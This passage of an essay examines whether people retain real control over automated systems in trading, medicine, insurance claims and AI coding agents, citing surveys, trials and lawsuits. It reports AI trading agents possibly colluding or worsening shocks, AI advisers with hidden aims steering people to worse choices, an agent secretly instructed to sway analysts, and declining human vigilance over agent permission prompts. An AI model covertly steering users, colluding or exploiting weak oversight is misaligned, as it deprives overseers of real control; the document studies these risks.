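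The EU's technical rules require a designated person to authorise each new trading algorithm before a firm uses it. This probably does more good than an annual certificate, because the person can still refuse. But it would not have helped Knight if that person had approved the new code without asking whether it was installed on all eight servers.

### How much do firms let AI decide?

The programs in all three cases followed rules that people had written. AI agents could take over more of the work, including the choice of strategy, but few financial firms have let them do so. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, measured how much freedom firms give their agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions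 that people still controlled. Fewer let agents act: 46% did so within set restrictions, 22% with conditional autonomy and 2% with broad autonomy.

These figures cover all kinds of financial work, and firms appear to be more cautious about trading than about most other tasks. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The percentages are rough because only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices.

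Reliance on outside suppliers also weakens firms' control, largely regardless of how much autonomy the AI has. In the same survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. A bank may require a person to approve every trade and still depend on a model that nobody at the bank can properly assess. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank has then lost some of its real authority to the supplier.

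Central banks have grown more concerned about AI trading. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that AI in markets posed no systemic risk at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and leave markets short of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited.

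### Strategies that nobody chose

A learning system can find a profitable strategy that its owner never considered. Hall said in a 2024 speech, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), that a neural network trained only to make money might learn that it can profit by making a market shock worse. Its owner would have neither asked for this nor ruled it out.

Learning systems may also come to collude without being told to. Researchers at the Wharton School simulated a market in which AI programs traded with one another. According to 凤凰网, the programs could end up manipulating prices by responding repeatedly to each other's trades, even though they never communicated. For example, two programs might each learn by trial and error that trading aggressively earns more at first, but that the other soon responds in kind and both earn less. Both may then learn to hold back, much as two shops might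 keep their prices high without discussing it.

A simulation cannot show how often this would happen in a real market, where there are many more traders and conditions keep changing. But it raises a problem for existing controls. A limit on order size would not detect programs that hold back, because each of their orders would look normal. A kill switch would stop them, but someone would first need a reason to use it.

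Agents can also cause trouble together even when each behaves normally. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has said that many traders might rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. If those models all responded to bad news by selling, each firm could stay within its own limits while the market collapsed. The flash crash showed that programs with different owners can reinforce each other, and similar models might do so more often.

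In Project Logos, the Bank of England and other central banks are placing AI agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers to find out which design features lead them to herd, meaning to buy and sell together. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested that agents' objectives might include public policy goals. She also raised the idea of a kill switch for a whole market in case faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She thought that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

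### What made limits workable

Trading supports the view that people can give up individual decisions and still keep control at a higher level. A different limit at Citigroup would have cancelled the whole basket, and a limit connected to Knight's router could have stopped the orders almost at once. The official reports probably make this control look less effective than it is, because regulators do not publish a notice every time a hard block catches a typing mistake.

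Yet in all three cases, the people who set the limits had left an obvious gap. Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies in one trading group, and Citigroup already had the missing basket limit in New York. A limit that is too loose causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so nobody has a pressing reason to fix it. After losing nearly $7.5 million in 2011 because a system had traded on test data, Knight acted to prevent that mistake but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. People who work over the loop can therefore become inattentive too, and a mistake in a limit affects every order it covers.

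Limits also work unusually well in markets. Firms can use software to measure most of what they fear, such as order sizes, price changes and losses, almost instantly. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds with little harm, and can sometimes cancel bad trades afterwards. The insurer in the earlier example cannot measure whether a refusal is wrong in this way, because someone has to read the file. Regulators would face a similar difficulty with learning systems that collude, because they would have to work out what prices would have been if the programs had competed.

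## Do doctors still decide when software advises them?

Medicine lacks much of what makes limits work in trading. A missed cancer may not show up for two years, and nobody can cancel a wrong diagnosis the way an exchange cancels a bad trade. Hospitals therefore rely mainly on a human in the loop. Clinical decision support software gives health workers alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment advice, which a doctor or nurse then accepts or rejects.

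This arrangement can fail when doctors trust the software too little or too much. They dismiss almost all warnings of some kinds, including a few that could have protected a patient from serious harm. They also accept the software's wrong diagnoses in cases they might have diagnosed correctly on their own.

### Warnings that doctors ignore

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software can check it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. If the software finds a possible problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 5.1 million drug orders at two Saudi hospitals. These orders set off 4.4 million alerts, and staff overrode 95% of them, often without recording a reason.

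Orders for inpatients produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs. At that rate, a doctor who ordered ten drugs for a new patient would see about 32 alerts, and reading each one for ten seconds would take more than five minutes.

Override rates are lower in some other places. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug interactions at American primary care practices between 2009 and 2011, and found that staff overrode 60% of them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which studied alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, the rate was 78.2%. Earlier studies of similar alerts reported rates from 40% to more than 80%.

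Most of these overrides may be correct. The American researchers picked the 62 staff members who overrode warnings most often, reviewed eight overrides by each, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage. These percentages may not apply to staff who override warnings less often.

The software produces so many unnecessary warnings because it applies general rules with little information about the patient. Duplicate prescriptions are one of the most common reasons for an alert, but a doctor may be replacing one strength of a tablet with another. Patients with chronic diseases may need a drug despite its risks, and their doctors may see the same warning at every visit. Software companies also have little reason to remove a warning, because they could be blamed for leaving out a dangerous interaction and don't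 lose the time doctors waste on useless alerts.

After 19 irrelevant warnings, a doctor reasonably expects the same of the twentieth. If she clicks past it without reading it, she still controls the prescription, but she hasn't decided whether to accept the danger it describes. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often faulted overrides of drug allergy alerts, where the consequences can range from hives to anaphylactic shock. The trader at Citigroup similarly dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

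Even if doctors override 90% of alerts, the other 10% may prevent serious mistakes. In an earlier study, Glenn Chertow and colleagues found that the kidney-dosing system reduced inappropriate prescriptions for hospital patients with kidney problems. Override counts can also include alerts that doctors put off and dealt with later.

Hospitals could make important warnings easier to notice by removing unimportant ones. The American practices had screened out many minor interactions, and their staff accepted 40% of the warnings, compared with 5% in the Saudi hospitals. But the two sets of warnings covered different problems, so screening may explain only part of the difference.

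### Wrong diagnoses that doctors accept

Doctors seem much less willing to reject a diagnosis from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

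| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so these figures can't show how often radiologists make such mistakes with a real product. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with none, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the radiologists, not from bad advice misleading them.

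Bad advice may also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at those cancers, which gave them less chance to use their own expertise.

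Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Only nine people took part, too few to establish how much experience helps.

Some regulators hope that explanations will help clinicians spot AI errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two cases alone and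 six with AI. In three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with an explanation. The explanations seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but their true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

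The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmap could highlight low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. This evidence of the fault was visible, but to recognise it clinicians had to know what the heatmap meant and realise that bone density was irrelevant.

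Doctors sometimes dismiss a correct drug warning because it interrupts a decision they have already made, they have seen many useless alerts, and they can remove it with a click. They sometimes follow a wrong diagnosis from AI because the AI is usually right, it often gives its answer before they have settled on their own, and rejecting that answer may cause them trouble.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI rates it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's rating, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she must reassure the patient and document why she did not order a biopsy, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians as the final check shifts responsibility for safety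 from developers to doctors.

### When the AI gradually fails

Human oversight is also supposed to catch malfunctioning systems. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by asking 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, and 11 were more experienced doctors.

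The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but made it less accurate as the study went on. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before listening to the recording. The other half gave their own judgment before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

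Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI, so they caught some of its mistakes. Even when it was wrong about every recording, they were right more than half the time. But they did worse with the failing AI than people did unaided, based on the initial answers of the group that judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of those initial answers did not fall significantly during the experiment.

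Whether the participants oversaw the AI successfully therefore depends on the standard. They did better than the AI in the last three blocks, but patients would have been better off without the AI.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap could be due to chance (a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09).

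Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it becoming less reliable. Participants who judged first also became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers did not clearly get worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

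Like the claims officer with accurate software, someone who believed the 96% figure would have had good reason to defer. Their mistake would be to keep relying on it after the evidence had changed. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, they should expect to disagree with a 96%-accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, but with an AI that is always wrong they would disagree on about eight in ten.

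A hospital could count those disagreements across all its doctors. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, but they would need to track more than how often the AI reports a problem. In the experiment, the AI labelled six, seven, six and then five recordings as abnormal in successive blocks, each of which contained five abnormal recordings, so those totals would have revealed almost nothing. Having doctors judge first might therefore help the hospital by providing independent answers to compare with the AI's, even if it doesn't help the doctor with her current patient. It may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

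The experiment was artificial in several ways. Participants had no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. A system that is wrong every time is also unusual, and anyone who realised this could have got every answer right by reversing its advice. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, the experiment could not separate their effect from that of the AI's errors. In practice, malfunctions may be less obvious and doctors often have less time.

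### Letting AI decide who looks at what

AI can also direct people's attention without making the final decision. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

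The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

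The final results, published in January 2026, appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method no worse if its rate was at most 20% higher. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, from 93 cancers to 82, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

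Other results favour AI more clearly. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, though the researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening.

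A radiologist still read every image, but the AI's score determined which women got a second opinion. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, a single radiologist had to find it, and the lack of an AI mark may have influenced that reading. The trial cannot show how often this happened. But it tested the whole process on real patients, so its results reflect any cancers missed this way, and the process still found more cancers than two radiologists without AI.

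Whoever sets the cut-off now has much of the control. If screening managers also sent scans that scored 9 to two radiologists, more women would get a second opinion, but the programme would save less work. The managers are over the loop and can check their choice against interval cancers, although they have to wait two years for the results.

The rule for combining opinions also matters. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of several designs, finds that triage of this kind generally left the number of cancers found about the same, with 11% fewer women called back for more tests. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI also made little difference to the number of cancers found, but its effect on callbacks ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest increases came where a positive reading from either the radiologist or the AI was enough for a callback.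 In one trial, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, which raises the question of whether people should be able to overrule a system that is usually right.

### Doctors who sign insurance refusals

Some doctors who work for American health insurers resemble the claims officer in the earlier example. A California lawsuit accuses the insurer Cigna of using a system called PxDx to let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

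ProPublica, which revealed the practice in 2023, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple software for matching treatments with diagnoses and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care, though patients could still end up with the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the doctors' control, because nobody can check a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The case was still going on in late September 2026.

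UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, disputes that its software denies coverage. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on a comparison with earlier patients. Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. Potter says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

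UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If they are unsure whether Medicare's rules cover a patient, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says that only these doctors refuse coverage, and that they review each patient individually "without relying on nH Predict". Coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review, but they make the final decision on the date.

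Even if all of this is true, the program could still affect the outcome. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same speed, but nH Predict estimates 17 days for one and 24 for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews around those estimates, a doctor may consider ending the first patient's coverage a week earlier than the second's. This could happen even if the doctor never sees the estimate and applies Medicare's rules correctly on the day of the review. Researchers could test this by comparing similar patients who received different estimates.

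Targets for staff could give the estimate more influence over decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites the health news site STAT's reporting on internal documents that set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the program's estimate. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave a coordinator almost no room for her own judgment. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson says that the tool is only a guide to the care patients may need and that the lawsuit has no merit.

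The evidence doesn't support critics' frequent claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to the complaint, where the figure originates, about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would know little about the other 99,800 refusals, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter notes that private Medicare plans as a whole lost more than 80% of appeals against refusals of advance approval in 2023, so a high reversal rate is not specific to this program. It does suggest that the first reviews were often poor.

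A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, as mentioned in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). Since naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, the increase alone does not show that nH Predict was the cause.

In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let them pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court may therefore have to decide whether a doctor's formal authority over refusals is enough to keep that promise, or whether the doctor must have had a real influence on the decision.

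The March 2026 order gives the families some of the evidence they would need. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the program's goals, how it works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, as well as records of how the company evaluated and paid care coordinators. It does not have to reveal the source code. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about the premiums patients had paid, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

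No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors' judgment. Under the current timetable, set by Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

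## Do professionals steer AI agents that do whole pieces of work?

A doctor who sees an AI diagnosis has one recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself and makes many small choices before anyone sees a result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts leave the coding and calculation to the agent but still settle the questions that need judgment.

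Suppose the insurer wants to know whether back operations help its customers enough to be worth covering. The claims officer gives the job to an agent, which has to decide which patients to count, how long to follow them and what to do when their records stop. Each choice could be reasonable, but 20 choices with two options each allow about a million analyses (2^20), and she sees only one.

According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), human analysts also have to choose among plausible analyses, but an agent can try many of them quickly and cheaply. That makes it easier to report only a convenient one, and harder for anyone to notice. In his talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, the AI researcher Alex Tamkin contrasted agents with autocomplete, which lets a programmer read each suggestion before accepting it. He warned that people could lose track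 of many agents working on the same code, even if nobody misused them and no single agent was more capable than a human expert.

Anthropic found that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its agent for programming and similar work, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. People who knew the subject well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. This fits the view that human control is moving to a higher level instead of disappearing, although choices about how to do a job can also determine its result.

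### A trial with hidden coin flips

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of who makes such choices. The researchers asked 50 people with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to use Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members subsidised advice. Its board would extend the programme to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise end it, but the board had not defined productivity.

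Each analyst had to make four choices on the way to an answer. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, gives the options and how often analysts went with the one the agent favoured:

| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
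| How to compare farms | Changes since some farms enrolled, or levels of output adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Experts could defend either option in each row, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. If farms that got the advice grew 5% more and spent 3% more per hectare, their yield per unit of cost would be only about 2% higher (1.05 / 1.03 = 1.019). The board would extend the programme if it looked at yield per hectare, but end it if it looked at yield per unit of cost.

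For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Under instructions hidden from the analysts, the agent had to raise that option and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts guessed that it had these instructions.

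Across the four choices, analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the 38 cases where analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its recommendation, they changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent disputed two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst gave way on both, replying "Okay, let use you recomendation".

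Analysts usually had no stated opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, says the agent spoke first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Why a coin flip measures real authority

Researchers usually study overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. That method doesn't work for tasks that have no correct answer, and override rates don't show whether people accepted advice because they agreed with it or because they were careless.

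The coin flips avoid both problems. A coin flip has nothing to do with farming, so analysts who relied entirely on their own judgment would match it about half the time. If they match it much more often, the agent must have influenced them. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured this influence by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose the same option when the agent favoured the alternative. With analysts following the agent 86% of the time, the difference is:

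0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin decided about 72% of the choices (plausible range 60% to 83%). In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same choice however the coin landed. Half of those matched the coin by luck, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86% that matched.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over all four choices, but the agent had real authority over nearly three-quarters of them. In ordinary use, some of that authority would pass to whoever trained the agent or wrote its instructions.

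Deferring could still have been reasonable. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good has little reason to argue about them, just as an uninformed boss has little reason to reject a proposal. But in this case, two equally respectable methods could lead the board to opposite decisions.

### From small choices to the final recommendation

The researchers also randomly assigned the agent to favour either extending or ending the programme. Analysts recommended extending it 54% of the time when the agent favoured extension, and 36% when it favoured ending the programme. The planned analysis estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The researchers registered the plan publicly, but only after 17 analysts had started.

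The agent may have had less direct influence here because the board's threshold left little to decide once an analyst had an estimate. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This is weaker evidence than the 86% result, but the explanation is plausible because the claims officer is influenced in the same way when she decides from a summary she did not write.

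The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices without access to the conversation, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for the rest.

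The 15% figure may understate how aware the analysts were. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people often give a reason without saying who suggested it. Still, anyone checking these explanations to see whether a person had made the decisions would usually have found no mention of the agent.

### Is being persuaded a loss of control?

Good judgment includes changing one's mind after hearing a good argument, as scientists often do with colleagues. The agent in the trial argued honestly, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether it persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it.

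However, most analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, so the analysts' choices depended on which side of the argument they heard. An analyst who hears only one side may fully understand the reasons for her decision, but the agent still has much of the control over it.

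One way to tell whether an analyst is still in control of a decision is to ask whether she would have reached the same conclusion if the agent had argued for the other option. She is in control if she has weighed both options and agrees with the agent, but if she would have agreed either way, she has left the choice to the agent. That may be harmless if she knows she has done so and tells the board that the answer depends on the agent's choice.

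People may not notice the difference. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday financial and emotional decisions with AI advisers. Each decision had a best option, and some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one. Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants still called the adviser with only the hidden aim helpful, and 78.9% said the same of one that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Unlike the analysts in the farming trial, people whose advisers had a hidden aim ended up with worse choices, but in both experiments people's own impressions did not reliably reflect what had happened.

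The trial cannot show that AI is unusually persuasive, because no group worked with a human colleague who had the same hidden preferences. A confident colleague who spoke first might have won most of the arguments too. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, although a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest difference.

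Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent, and six of them (55%) made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it (6%). The agent users also typically finished faster, in 65 minutes instead of 90. The analysts chose which group to join, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the agent does prevent serious errors, a cooperative might reasonably accept its influence over a few debatable choices.

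### When every agent prefers the same method

The experiment assigned the agent's preferences by coin flip, which is not how agents normally choose them. Without assigned preferences, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. It might argue for them less forcefully than an agent told to do so, so the 86% figure may not apply to everyday work.

Agents that consistently prefer one method could still affect a profession more than agents with random preferences. Suppose 100 teams study similar questions and would split evenly between two methods without AI. If their agents had random preferences, the teams would still split about evenly. If all the agents favoured the same method and people followed them as often as in the trial, about 86 teams would use it. Readers might mistake this for agreement among experts, a risk of false consensus that the researchers also raise.

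Ordinary quality checks would miss the problem because, as KIberblick points out, each choice is defensible, so a reviewer who looks only for errors will find none. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) says that before signing an analysis he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions.

### Approving steps and rejecting plans

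Claude Code's permission prompts let the user approve or reject individual actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

The gap suggests that people pay more attention to a description of what the agent intends to do than to a long series of technical steps, though most commands are safe and rejecting a plan may be a normal part of improving it. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point stopped reviewing at least some steps, either by switching off the prompts or by telling the software not to ask again about certain commands.

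Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by having a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that vigilance falls when problems are rare. An automatic check stopped more of the same commands than the testers did.

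These figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not destroy their own files, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do harm. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, although they didn't know what the test measured. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why an automatic check would replace most prompts by default, a change that lets customers leave its agents running for longer.

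Even so, a user could refuse many commands and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that a user refuses 3% of all commands, or 300. If she catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate, she will refuse only one or two of the 10 and approve the rest, so she will have little control over the commands that matter most even though she reviews every command.

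### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents in their own jobs. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The study relied on what developers said they did, so it can't show how many errors they caught.

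Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some listed things it must never delete or maintained a file of standing instructions, while others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up and did not know who had chosen the model. Developers also drafted plans with their agents, split large jobs into small ones and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

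Detailed instructions can also reduce an agent's influence over data analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent analysed medical data designed to show a harmful effect. When the task presented the exposure as a vaccine, the agent found an effect in only 12% of runs. With the same evidence, this rose to 28% when the researchers asked for the total effect, and to 46% when they also explained that some of the variables recorded events after the exposure. Adjusting for such events can hide part of an effect, but only a user who already understood this problem could have given the better instructions.

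Developers rarely watched their agents at work. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning, and some suspected trouble only when the agent ran for an unusually long time. Correcting an agent partway through a task often failed, so developers stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues think close monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. The same habits would be riskier with agents that run for hours.

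Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and how thoroughly they checked depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because developers did not know the code as well as if they had written it. One spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as adjusting a font size. When an agent fixed one problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

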